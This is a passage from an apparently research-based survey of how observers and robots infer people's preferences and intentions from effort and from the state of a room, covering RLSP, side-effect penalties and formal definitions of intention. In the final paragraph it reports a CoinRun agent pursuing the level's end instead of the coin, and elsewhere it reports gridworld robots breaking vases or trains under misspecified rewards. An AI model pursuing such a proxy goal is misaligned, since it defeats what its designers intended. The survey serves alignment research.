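In another experiment, 160 people imagined two exits, one with an everyday object, such as a plant or a chair, near it. They knew that someone was trying to tell them something about that exit, but not what. When the object stood in the middle of the doorway, 87.5% thought it meant they should stay out. When it stood to one side, 60% did, which was not reliably different from guessing. Lopez-Brau also reports a version with 133 adults from the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon. When the object was in the doorway, about 86% thought the owner wanted them to stay away, compared with 30% when it was beside the doorway.

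Position mattered much less when an object had a well-known meaning. With traffic cones, construction tape and rope barriers, all participants thought they should avoid a doorway the object blocked, and 93% thought so when the object stood beside the doorway. A robot therefore needs to know local conventions as well as how hard an object would be to step over. It also needs to check that someone put the object there deliberately, which was assumed in these experiments. Lopez-Brau notes that a wallet or a football in the same doorway would not look like a message, because someone could have dropped the wallet and the football could have rolled there.

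### What effort reveals about value

Putting a hat on a chair takes almost no effort, but many other arrangements take work, and the amount of work is evidence of how much somebody wanted the result. Once an observer has reconstructed the actions behind a scene, they can estimate how much effort those actions took.

Psychologists call the reasoning that connects cost with value the naive utility calculus, "naive" because it describes everyday thinking rather than economic theory. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, set out its three assumptions: people act to get as much utility as they can, utility is reward minus cost, and the cost of an action depends on both the person and the situation. Climbing the same flight of stairs, for example, has a higher cost for someone with a bad knee. If people act only when the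 reward exceeds the cost, then the cost of an action sets a minimum for the reward they expected. Someone who accepted a cost of 5 must have expected a reward greater than 5.

Since people make mistakes, the floor is not completely firm. In an invented example, a result is worth either 2 or 8 to someone, and the two values are equally probable beforehand. The probability that they act is the logistic function of reward minus cost:

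P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward − cost)))

This is the noisily rational model with b = 1 and two options, acting and doing nothing. At a cost of 1, the person acts with probability 0.73 if the reward is 2 and 0.999 if it is 8. Both are high, so seeing them act raises the probability of the higher reward only from 0.5 to 0.58. At a cost of 5, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95, and seeing them act raises it to 0.95. The same formula gives the result if they do not act:

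| Cost of acting | Probability that the reward is 8, if the person acted | Probability that the reward is 8, if the person did not act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.47 |

Someone who doesn't bother to do an easy thing almost certainly doesn't value the result much, whereas someone who passes up a very hard one may still value it highly. *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility* applies this reasoning to people who fail to check whether their actions will hurt others. If checking would have been easy, their failure suggests that they do not care, but if it would have taken great effort, they may care and have found it too much work. In a house, a crooked picture frame that anyone could straighten in a second is fairly good evidence that nobody minds it, as long as they have noticed it. A crack in the ceiling is not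 good evidence of this, because it takes much more work to repair.

Liu and colleagues tested whether babies make this kind of inference. They showed 80 ten-month-olds cartoons in which a character could go to either of two others. In the first experiment, the character jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump a medium one. For the second target, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. These choices set lower and upper limits on how much the character valued each target, and they imply that it valued the second more. The character then stood between the two with no barriers and went to one of them. If the babies had worked out which target it valued more, they should have looked longer when it chose the first.

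The researchers repeated the experiment with ramps and with gaps in the ground. Average looking times were:

| Obstacle | Babies | Character chose the less valued target | Character chose the more valued target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers of different heights | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps of different steepness | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps of different widths | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

Looking times varied widely from baby to baby, but the difference was statistically significant in each experiment. The character had reached both targets equally often, so the babies could not simply have been counting visits. The ramps ruled out differences in distance and speed, and the gaps ruled out differences in how high the character climbed. The three obstacles had physical effort in common. The experiments did not cover other burdens, such as risk or the mental effort of planning, which are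 often the main ones in writing software.

### What less effort would have produced

Only the part of the effort behind a scene that went into a particular feature is evidence that someone wanted that feature. Suppose someone takes an hour to put 200 books on a shelf in alphabetical order, and could have shelved them in any order in 20 minutes. The extra 40 minutes are evidence that they wanted alphabetical order, while the other 20 are evidence only that they wanted the books on the shelf. If the books had come out of their boxes already in order, keeping them that way would have taken no extra time, so the order would be weak evidence that this person wanted it.

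To measure the effort behind a feature, an observer therefore has to estimate the counterfactual, which is what the person would have ended up with if they had done everything else but had not tried to produce the feature.

For features that decay, the counterfactual is what would have happened without upkeep. A living fern that has survived for months in a dry office is evidence that somebody keeps watering it, whereas a plastic fern would look the same after months of neglect. If each watering takes an effort of 1 in the example above, one watering raises the probability of the higher reward to just 0.58, but ten raise it to 0.96, slightly more than a single act with an effort of 5. Small efforts can therefore add up to strong evidence if each was a separate decision. Similarly, a software test that programmers have repaired after every change to the code is better evidence that they want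 it than a test that has never failed.

When people assign credit and blame for collaborative work, they consider both how hard others tried and whether a different level of effort could have changed the outcome. *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks* (Xiang, Landy and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 717 participants, in which the model that best matched participants' judgements included both factors.

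However, people can be responsible for outcomes they didn't want. Someone who could easily have prevented a spill may deserve blame for it even if they didn't want the floor wet. The experiments show that people can compare effort with its alternatives, but they don't show that people do this when inferring preferences from a room.

A follow-up paper, *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all now several generations old. These models judged people mostly by force, meaning how much they actually did, whereas humans gave weight to how hard people tried or could have tried. Force is a poor guide to how much someone values a result. If a removal worker and a frail tenant each move the same heavy box across a room, the force is the same, but the tenant's effort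 is much better evidence that someone wanted the box there.

### When effort misleads

An observer who misjudges how much effort an action took will misjudge how much the person valued the result. A programmer can rename a function in 400 places with a single command. An observer who imagines 400 edits by hand might put the effort at 5 when it was 1, and so conclude that the probability of the higher reward is 0.95 when it should be 0.58. Observers can also underestimate effort. Someone with a bad back who puts a suitcase on top of a wardrobe has made more effort than a healthy observer would guess. An observer who is unsure how much effort was involved should average over the possibilities, and will usually end up less confident.

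Effort may also have served another goal. Someone who drags a sofa across the room to find a lost ring has worked hard, but not because they want the sofa by the window. The effort sets a minimum for the total value the person expected to gain, but it doesn't show how much of that value they expected from each result. Finding the ring may account for all of it. Moving the sofa back would take more work, so if it is still by the window a day later, that is weak evidence that anyone likes it there.

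*Reading the room*, a study of children and adults, looked at a milder version of this problem. A toy on a high shelf might be one its owner seldom plays with, or a favourite kept away from a younger brother. The researchers showed 72 children aged five to ten toys in high and low places, with or without other children who might take them, and asked what the owners preferred. Children aged six and seven considered both where the toy was and whether other children were around, as adults did. The youngest children did not, although in a second experiment four- and five-year-olds could predict where an owner would put a toy when they knew the owner's preferences and who else was around. Inferring a preference from where a toy is kept seems to be harder than predicting where its owner will put it.

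Habit causes a different error. If the person who waters the fern does it every Monday without thinking, the ten waterings are closer to one decision than to ten, so the figure of 0.96 is too high. The original decision may also be out of date, as when someone still lays the table for four after one of the children has left home. This does not make habitual features accidental, as Kirsh's cooks show. But seeing what a person does when a habit becomes inconvenient is a better way to find out whether it still serves a purpose than counting how often they have repeated it.

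Finally, people value many things that took them no effort. A tenant may love a lamp that the previous tenant left behind, and a company may depend on a default setting that nobody ever chose. High effort implies that the reward was at least large enough to justify it, but low effort doesn't rule out a large reward. In the example, an act that took 1 unit of effort still made the higher reward slightly more probable. A robot that ranked everything in the flat by the work behind it would put the lamp near the bottom and might throw it out. Sometimes the effort goes into avoiding something. If the lamp stands in a narrow passage and the tenant has squeezed past it for a year without knocking it over, its survival is evidence of care, even though nobody has touched it.

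## Learning what someone wants from a single observed state

Most people who walk into a room and find a large house of cards on the table will take care not to knock it over. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, explain this by noting that the cards did not stack themselves. Someone must have worked hard on them, and would not have done so without caring about the result. They rule out past experience as the explanation because most people have never been in that situation, and evolution because hunter-gatherers did not come across houses of cards.

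Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), which learns preferences from a single observed state. The cookie-crumb model only chose between a few possible destinations, but RLSP infers a whole reward function, which covers what a person avoided as well as what they pursued.

In the main example, Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door. The robot's reward function gives it points only for being at the door, so it takes the shortest path, which goes through a vase. The robot can predict that the vase will break, but its reward function doesn't penalize this. Alice forgot to mention the vase, as people easily do with things that are already the way they want them.

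*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains how the robot could have worked this out. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it. If she had not cared, she would probably have walked into it at some point. The remaining explanation is that she wanted it intact. The room also has a carpet, but walking on it leaves no mark. The robot would find the carpet in the same state whether or not Alice minded people walking on it, so it cannot infer her preference.

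### Adding up the possible pasts

RLSP needs many inputs in advance: the room's possible states, the available actions, the dynamics, a list of features such as the number of broken vases, and the number of steps for which Alice has been acting. It also needs either the starting state or a probability for each possible starting state. The only observation is the state of the room when the robot arrives, written s₀.

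The reward for a state s is a weighted sum of its features:

r(s) = θ₁ f₁(s) + θ₂ f₂(s) + …

Here f₁(s) might be the number of broken vases and θ₁ the weight Alice gives them. A negative weight means she wants fewer. The algorithm is meant to find the weights, together called θ.

RLSP assumes that Alice is noisily rational at every step, and that the value of an action includes the reward she can expect later as well as now. Shah and colleagues took this assumption from a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning that uses complete recordings of what someone did. RLSP has no recording, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have ended in the observed state:

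P(s₀ | θ) = sum over all pasts of P(past, s₀ | θ)

Suppose Alice has crossed the room once a day for ten days, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. Only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of routes leaves the vase intact. If Alice does not care about the vase, all the sequences are equally probable, so the probability of finding it intact is 1 in 1,024. If she cares enough to take the clear route 95% of the time, the probability is 0.95^10, or about 0.6. An intact vase is therefore about 613 times as probable if she cares as if she does not.

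The most direct way to find the weights would be to try every possible reward function, simulate what Alice would have done under each, and keep those that lead to the observed room. There are far too many for that. RLSP starts from a guess and improves it step by step using the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to make the observed state more probable:

gradient of ln P(s₀ | θ) = sum over all pasts of P(past | s₀, θ) × gradient of ln P(past, s₀ | θ)

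The first factor is how probable a particular past is, given the observed state and the current weights. The second is the change in the weights that would make that past more probable. The result is an average over all the pasts, in which more plausible pasts count more and any that would have broken the vase contribute nothing. Changing the weights changes which pasts are plausible, so the algorithm recalculates the average after each change until the weights settle.

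RLSP moves forward through time and keeps a running total for each state that combines all the ways of reaching it, so it does not have to list the pasts one by one. This makes the calculation manageable, but only in a world small enough for a program to list every state.

### Why a lucky outcome is not a choice

People do not choose everything that follows from their actions. For a single past, the gradient has three parts:

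gradient = features observed along the past − features expected from its starting point + correction for luck

The first two parts raise the weight of any feature that appeared more often than it would have under the current weights. On their own, they would raise the weight of features that appeared by luck, as if Alice had wanted them. The correction sums, over all her steps, the difference between the features she could expect on average after her action and the features she could expect from the state that actually followed.

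For example, suppose Alice's only decision is whether to enter a free raffle. Each entry has a 1 in 100 chance of winning a toaster, and she has no other way to get one. The robot finds a toaster in her kitchen. If it initially assumes she has no interest in toasters, the probability that she enters is 0.5, so the expected number of toasters at the start is 0.005. The first two parts of the gradient are then 1 − 0.005 = 0.995, which would push the weight on toasters up strongly. But after entering she could expect only 0.01 toasters and she got 1, so the correction is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, which reduces the total to 0.005.

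If she had instead picked up a free toaster she was certain to get, the correction would be zero and the total would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The toaster she won is evidence only a hundredth as strong, because she chose a 1% chance of a toaster.

This protection depends on modelling Alice's actions separately from their results. Jeon and colleagues later modelled the observed state as though the person had picked it directly from all possible states. They score each state by the average reward of the histories that end in it, and the state's probability rises exponentially with this score. That formula does not include the odds of the raffle, so with b = 1 and the same first guess, the toaster would raise the weight by 0.5 whether Alice had won it or picked it up.

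### Penalising change instead

A robot can also avoid breaking vases without learning anything about Alice, if it loses points for changing things. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the usual approach, which penalises departures from a baseline, often what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two such penalties. The simpler one grows as the room's features move away from those the robot first observed. The other, relative reachability, penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. It therefore penalises breaking a vase, because the robot can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact.

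Doing nothing is often a sensible default for a robot because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. But a robot that follows this default too strictly would never wash a mug. Shah and Krasheninnikov imagine a robot that goes out to buy coffee when its owner asks for some, because making it would affect the water and the coffee maker.

RLSP has a similar problem. The observed state usually scores highest under the inferred reward, so a robot that followed this reward alone would tend to leave everything as it was. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this a "status quo bias". The researchers therefore added the inferred reward to the one Alice had specified:

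final weights = inferred weights + λ × specified weights

The number λ sets how much Alice's specified reward counts compared with the state of the room. The researchers tuned λ for the penalty methods as well as for RLSP, and tested all the methods in gridworlds, which are small maps made of squares. In every test except the easier version of the battery test, the specified reward left out something Alice wanted.

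| Environment | Specified reward alone | Penalty for deviation | Penalty for lost reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train on a track | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple trees and a basket | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, train mentioned in the instructions | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
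| Batteries, train not mentioned | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train tests whether a method can distinguish what people do from what happens anyway. The train runs around a track by itself and breaks if the robot steps on it. RLSP learned that broken trains were bad but gave no weight to the train's position, because it didn't need Alice's preferences to explain where the train was. The robot with the deviation penalty broke the train immediately, since a broken train stays where it is.

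In the apple environment, the specified reward was zero, so the robot had to find its own task. The basket had been empty when Alice started and now contained two apples. RLSP gave positive weight to apples in the basket and negative weight to apples on the trees, and the robot went on to harvest more. RLSP also gave a small positive weight to carrying apples, although Alice carried them only to get them into the basket. Neither penalty could have led to harvesting, because penalties only discourage a robot from changing things.

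In the battery environment, the train stopped after ten steps without a new battery, and used batteries were never replaced. Using one up would normally count as damage. Alice had started with two batteries and now had one, and the train was running. RLSP inferred from this that she wanted it to keep running, so the robot put the last battery in the train even when its instructions mentioned only the door. Both penalties treated this as a side effect to avoid.

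*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes penalties easier to tune. It builds on attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that greatly change how well the system could pursue a range of other goals. The new version adjusts the penalty's strength during use and gives a mathematical guarantee on how often the system will break the limits. This could help with the easier battery task, where a fixed penalty worked only if it was small. But no strength would have worked in the harder version, because the robot still wouldn't have known that Alice wanted the train to run.

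### When the robot does not know the past

In the last environment, the robot knew that Alice had started in the bottom left corner, and the vase was far from the shortest path between there and her goal. She would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so its being intact was not evidence of her wishes. RLSP therefore gave the vase almost no weight, and the robot broke it by walking through it.

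Shah and colleagues then reran the tests without telling the robot where Alice had started. The robot now treated every state as an equally likely starting point, including some with Alice at the purple door. From there, the shortest path to her goal went through the vase, so the unbroken vase was evidence that she had avoided it, and the robot went around it.

Leaving Alice's starting point unknown also corrected a mistake in the first room. With a known starting point, RLSP had given the carpet a small positive weight, as if Alice liked walking on it, because most of the few paths that fitted the evidence happened to cross it. When she could have started in more places, many of the possible paths missed the carpet, and its weight fell to almost zero.

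Considering more possible pasts also weakened some correct conclusions. The weight against broken vases shrank in the first room, since Alice might have started somewhere that gave her no chance to break one. The weight on apples in the basket shrank too, because one or two might have been there before she arrived. The robot still behaved well in both cases. However, it spared the distant vase only because it considered starting points that were wrong. A robot with an accurate record of Alice's movements would again have no reason to protect that vase unless it had a penalty for change or an instruction from her.

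The robot may also be wrong about how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. In the ten-day example, a robot that thinks Alice has crossed the room only once will calculate that the intact vase is 1.9 times as probable if she cares about it as if she doesn't, instead of 613 times.

If the robot assumes Alice has been acting for longer than she has, it still learns what to avoid but can miss what she was trying to achieve. A vase is better evidence that someone is protecting it the longer it has survived, but two apples are weaker evidence that someone wants apples if they took longer to collect. Suppose Alice has 50 possible actions at each step, one of which adds an apple to the basket, and the robot considers only the immediate reward of each. If she collected the two apples in five steps, she added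 an apple 40% of the time, and the best-fitting weight on apples is about 3.5. If she took 100 steps, she added one 2% of the time, as often as she would by choosing at random, so the best-fitting weight is 0.

In the battery environment, overestimating how long Alice had been acting led RLSP to infer an even stranger past. If she had been there for 100 steps, the only explanation for the room's state was that she had let the train stand idle and then put in a battery at the 98th step. Hardly any reward function would make someone do that. Performance dropped, but at worst to about the level of a robot that followed the specified reward alone.

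The extra confidence about the vase did no harm in these tests because Alice did want it intact. If she had only just arrived and didn't care about the vase, the same error would have made the robot protect something that had survived by luck. The assumption is even harder to satisfy in a real home, because RLSP uses a single duration for the whole room, while a bookcase may have been in place for ten years and a newspaper only since breakfast.

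### From small grids to simulated bodies

A simulated body has joints that can bend to any angle, so a program can't list all its states. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) introduced a version called Deep RLSP, which samples likely pasts instead of adding up all of them.

Deep RLSP works backwards from the observed state using two learned models. The inverse policy predicts which action has just led to this state, and the inverse dynamics model predicts the state in which that action began. By alternating between them, the program can build a past of any length. It then simulates forwards, using the behaviour that is best under its current reward function, and compares the two:

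gradient ≈ features along the simulated past − features along the forward simulation

If the simulated past contains more of some feature, the weight on that feature rises. The program retrains its behaviour on the new reward and repeats the comparison until the two match. The resulting reward function leads to behaviour that could have produced the observed state. The comparison does not correct for luck. This could matter in a kitchen, though it makes little difference in a simulator where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

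The program also learns the features instead of using hand-written ones. A neural network compresses each state into a short list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The program trains this network and the inverse dynamics model on recordings of the simulated body moving at random. It trains the inverse policy on recordings of its own current behaviour. None of this needs human feedback, whereas Lindner and Shah report that a method that learns from people's judgements of pairs of video clips needed 750 such judgements to teach one of these bodies to run.

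They tested Deep RLSP in MuJoCo, a physics simulator often used to teach simulated bodies to walk. They gave it a single state from one of two standard bodies, a Cheetah or a Hopper, that had already learned to move forward. Deep RLSP learned to move forward from that state, though not as well as programs trained on the true reward. The task was easier than it sounds, because a MuJoCo state includes speeds as well as positions and so gives some information about how the body was moving.

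In a harder test, the single state came from a Cheetah balancing on its front leg. The copy learned roughly the right posture, but its head sometimes touched the ground and it did not balance very well. There was no reward function for balancing, so the researchers judged the result by watching videos.

These results show that a single state can be enough to recover a skill in a continuous world. They are weaker evidence that Deep RLSP could use the state of a room to learn what people want. The program controlled the same body that had produced the state, so it could copy the behaviour it inferred. A household robot would have to learn from people whose bodies and tasks differ from its own, and often from several people at once. The MuJoCo tests were also about imitation, and Lindner and Shah describe learning rules, such as not breaking vases, as a promising use for later work.

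They did not expect their simple way of training the models to work in much larger environments or on real robots, and hoped that better methods for learning dynamics would help. Researchers have since built models that run backwards, but for other purposes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) trains one on recorded events in reverse order to help explain an artificial agent's decisions. Like Deep RLSP's inverse dynamics model, it predicts an earlier state from a later state and an action. *Σ-LeWM* (2026) trains a robot's model to predict backwards as well as forwards because this improves how the model represents the world. The robot plans using only the forward model.

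Other recent systems each cover one half of the problem. *See the past* (2025), like the work of Bacca and colleagues, uses heat traces to work out what someone has just done in a real room, such as sitting and holding a book, but does not infer a reward function. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) infers rewards from behaviour. It trains a network on examples of behaviour with known rewards, without assuming that people are noisily rational. But it needs recordings of behaviour, so a robot that sees only a room would first have to reconstruct what happened there, and any error in the reconstruction would carry over into the inferred reward.

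Most research on learning rewards relies on more direct evidence. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) compares six sources, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, but not the observed state. Some robots do use a scene as evidence. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026), objects already on the shelves help predict where a user wants the rest, but the method does not simulate how those objects got there.

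### Errors in the model of the world

RLSP is sensitive to small errors in what the robot knows. Like the robot that did not know its floor sloped, a robot that can see dust but does not know that it settles by itself will assume Alice put it there. It will then conclude that she likes her vases dusty and may try to keep them that way.

The choice of features can cause equally large errors. If the list has no feature for broken vases, the robot cannot learn to protect them. If it has a separate feature for every possible arrangement of the room, the best explanation is a reward function that rewards only the exact arrangement the robot found, so every crumb and crooked picture would look deliberate. Shah and colleagues avoided this by writing a short list of sensible features for each gridworld. Deep RLSP learns its features by training a network to compress states, but that training doesn't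 specifically favor the things people care about.

Better models of the world should make these errors less common, but they would help less with the batteries. One battery was gone and the train was running, and from this RLSP inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. It treated the missing battery partly as a goal, when it was a side effect of keeping the train running. Shah and colleagues describe the two preferences as nearly indistinguishable here, since putting a battery in the train satisfies both. In a house with a rubbish bin, the two would lead to different actions, and a robot acting on the supposed dislike of batteries might throw the spares away.

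RLSP also returns only one set of weights, so the robot cannot tell that another set would fit almost as well. The researchers tried a version that estimates a probability for every set of weights, but it was slower and noisier, and they did not develop it further. With those probabilities, the robot could have detected that it was unsure about batteries and should ask Alice.

Another problem is that RLSP assumes Alice's plans ended when the robot arrived, so everything she has done must have served its purpose by then. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it finds a living room full of packed boxes and may conclude that she likes living among them. She put the boxes there deliberately, but only to prepare for the move.

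People also value conditions that nobody produced, such as oxygen in the air, an example Shah and colleagues give. Human actions did not put the oxygen there, so RLSP would not infer that anyone cares about it. Shah and colleagues think this hardly matters for household robots but may become important for more capable AI systems, which could affect things that people have never had to protect.

### Separating standing preferences from tasks

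Shah argues that the observed state is particularly good evidence of what a robot should not change, which people tend to leave out of their instructions. Software agents still make mistakes about these unstated preferences. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) found that agents had no plan to undo a change to a device in 64% of cases where the user's request implied that the change was temporary, such as reducing on-screen motion during a video-editing session.

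The observed state is worse evidence of what the robot should do next. If Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward will not favour tidiness, even if she has just asked the robot to tidy up. Adding the inferred reward to the reward for her request only sets how much each counts. Shah proposes treating the inferred reward as a starting belief, which the robot updates as it learns more from the person.

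Shah and colleagues also suggest splitting the inferred reward into two parts. One would cover the task Alice happened to be doing, such as walking to the black door. The other would cover what she wants to stay the same whatever she is doing, such as the vase being intact. The robot could then ignore her old task and carry out its own instructions while protecting what she wants kept.

A single state from one person is not enough to separate the two parts, but states from several people with different tasks might be. If ten people cross the room to ten different doors and all walk round the vase, avoiding it was probably not part of any one person's errand.

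## Separating what was aimed at from what came with it

RLSP inferred from a missing battery that Alice disliked batteries, when she had only wanted the train to run. A counterfactual test would have exposed the mistake. Alice would still have put the battery in if doing so had not used it up, so she did not act in order to use it up. In general, a feature was part of the point if the person would have acted differently had the action not produced it, and a side effect if they would have done the same thing anyway. Duff's test is whether the action fails without the effect, whereas this test is whether the person would still have chosen the action, which an observer can calculate from the person's rewards and options.

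### An open window

Suppose Dana walks into a hot office and opens the window. A breeze cools the room and blows some papers onto the floor. The cool room is her end, the breeze is her means and the scattered papers are a side effect. She values a cool room at 10, papers on the floor at −2 and getting up at −1, so opening the window is worth 7 to her, compared with 0 for leaving it shut.

Opening the window would have been worth −3 if the breeze hadn't cooled the room and −1 if there had been no breeze, so she would have left it shut in either case. If the papers had stayed put, opening it would have been worth 9, and she would still have opened it.

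This simple version of the test fails when a person has two reasons and either would have been enough. Suppose the office also smells of paint, and getting rid of the smell is worth another 10, so opening the window is worth 17. With only one of the two benefits, it would still be worth 7. Dana would open it for either benefit alone, so the test implies that she was aiming at neither.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, avoid this by supposing that the person gets an effect for free instead of losing it. A person who does action a intends to affect a set of outcomes Y if, for some alternative action a′,

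expected value of a ≤ expected value of a′ with Y fixed as a would have made it

and no smaller set within Y passes the same test. If Dana gets a cool room for free and leaves the window shut, she has 10, which is less than 17. The same is true if she only gets rid of the smell. If she gets both, she has 20 and no reason to stand up, so she intended both. Adding the scattered papers to the set gives 18, which is still more than 17, but the set already passes without them, so they are not part of what she intended.

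*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition. In its version, an agent intended an outcome if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Both definitions give the same answers in the original office example, without the paint. Dana intended both the cool room and the breeze, since with a free breeze and a shut window she would have 8 instead of 7.

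The definitions disagree when chance is involved. Suppose that on rare days the building's air conditioning comes on by itself and makes the room perfect, whether or not the window is open. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the intended outcome as the best one the person thinks might follow their action. Dana would therefore intend a perfect room, which she cannot influence, rather than the cool room she got up for. Ward and colleagues point out this problem and count an outcome as intended only in circumstances where the action makes a difference to it. Under their definition, Dana intends a cool room on ordinary days and does not intend the perfect room on the rare days.

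### Ends, means and things people care about

Neither definition distinguishes Dana's end from her means. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to do so. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper objects that the method of Orseau and colleagues could mistake such a rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does.

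In their main example, a mouse on an icy floor chooses whether to move to the square on its left or the one on its right. It moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by choosing right and 30% by choosing left. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slipped, and the mouse knew this, it would choose left. But if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice. The mouse's position is therefore only a means to getting the cheese, which is an end because the mouse adjusts to changes in where the cheese is even though nothing further depends on getting it.

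The same test shows that Dana values the breeze only as a means. If it no longer affected the temperature or the papers, she would not care whether the window let in a breeze. More surprisingly, the test shows that she cares about the papers, although she never aimed to scatter them. Suppose the room will stay cool whatever she does, but the papers will blow about unless she opens the window. She would get up and open it, because that is worth 9 and sitting still is worth 8.

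| Feature | Did Dana intend it? (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner; Ward and colleagues) | Does she care about it for its own sake? (Kenton and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Cool room | Yes | Yes |
| Breeze | Yes | No |
| Papers on the floor | No | Yes, she would rather avoid it |
| Papers on the floor, if she doesn't mind them | No | No |

A robot needs the first column to identify what Dana was trying to do, so that it can help, and the second to identify what to be careful with while helping. If it treated the papers as unimportant because scattering them was a side effect, it would keep scattering them.

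Kenton and colleagues also argue that a thermostat is not an agent by their definition, because it would keep switching on the device in a cold room even if someone had replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Similarly, a program that aligns columns in source code would keep aligning them if nobody read the code. The person who installed the program might not have done so had they known nobody would read the code, so any wish for straight columns is that person's.

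### Inferring intention from a single choice

These calculations assume the observer knows what Dana values, but usually the observer has to work out her values and intentions together. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) used the trolley problem to study how people do this. In the problem, a runaway trolley will kill the people on the main track unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill others.

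The researchers told 100 people about a man called Hank who had thrown the switch. There were 11 versions, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. For each version, participants said whether Hank had acted in order to kill those on the side track, whether he had acted in order to save those on the main track, and whether throwing the switch was morally permissible.

Participants were most likely to think Hank meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, and when he sent the trolley towards his brother. This is another example of explaining away. Suppose one person in ten wants as many deaths as possible, the rest want as few as possible, and everyone makes the choice that suits them 95% of the time. If Hank saves five people and kills one, the probability that he wanted deaths is 0.6%. If he saves one and kills five, it is 68%. The probability is much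 lower in the first case because saving five people is enough to explain his choice. Participants judged Hank more charitably than this invented example would predict, since in every version they were more likely to think he had acted to save than to kill.

The researchers' model infers intentions, desires and moral norms together, and its predictions correlated at 0.97 with participants' answers. It has five adjustable parameters, but a version with three did nearly as well, at 0.95. The task was easier than interpreting a room, since participants knew both of Hank's options and exactly what each would do.

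Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also describe a track with two switches. The first sends the trolley away from one person and towards five, and the second diverts it again onto an empty track. Someone who has thrown only the first switch seems to be aiming at the five, unless the observer realises that they plan to throw the second. Similarly, emptying every drawer onto the floor makes sense only as the first step in tidying a room.

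### How the answer depends on the model

In another version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley will stop only if it hits the man on the loop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that whether the person at the switch intends the man's death depends on how the modeller chooses the variables. If the hit and the death are separate variables, the person intends the hit but not the death, because a hit that the man survived would also stop the trolley. If one variable covers both, the person intends the death.

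They also discuss a case in which their definition misses an obvious goal. Studying lowers a student's utility by 1, but it gets her good grades, which add 10, and the grades will get her a job, which adds another 10. If she got the grades without studying, she would still get the job. The grades therefore pass the test alone, and the job is not part of the smallest set, so the definition implies that she did not intend to get it. Adding a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment at getting good grades fixes this. Ward and colleagues keep the smallest-set rule, so their definition also leaves out the job when the model includes only grades and a job.

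*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a similar objection to *Discovering Agents*. A modeller can draw the same causal model with or without separate variables for how each part works, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two drawings. The paper proposes a measure of degree instead of a yes-or-no answer.

For a robot, choosing the variables is the same problem as choosing the features in RLSP. If the robot's list includes "the window is open" but not "the room is cool", it can conclude at most that Dana likes open windows.

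Whether a result was intended also depends on what the person would otherwise have done. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was no job, but only the second if it was another job with the same pay. An observer who is wrong about the alternatives will misread the aim.

### Changing the situation to see what happens

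When the person is still around, an observer can test these counterfactuals instead of calculating them. Under the behavioural version of Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does once that outcome is guaranteed, so the observer does not need to know the agent's rewards. For example, to test whether Dana opens the window to cool the room, a robot could turn on the air conditioning before she arrives. If she leaves the window shut, cooling was probably her aim. If she opens it anyway, she may want fresh air.

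Ward and colleagues apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level. An AI agent trained on such levels ran to the end and seemed to be aiming for the coin. But when researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed its route when the coin moved.

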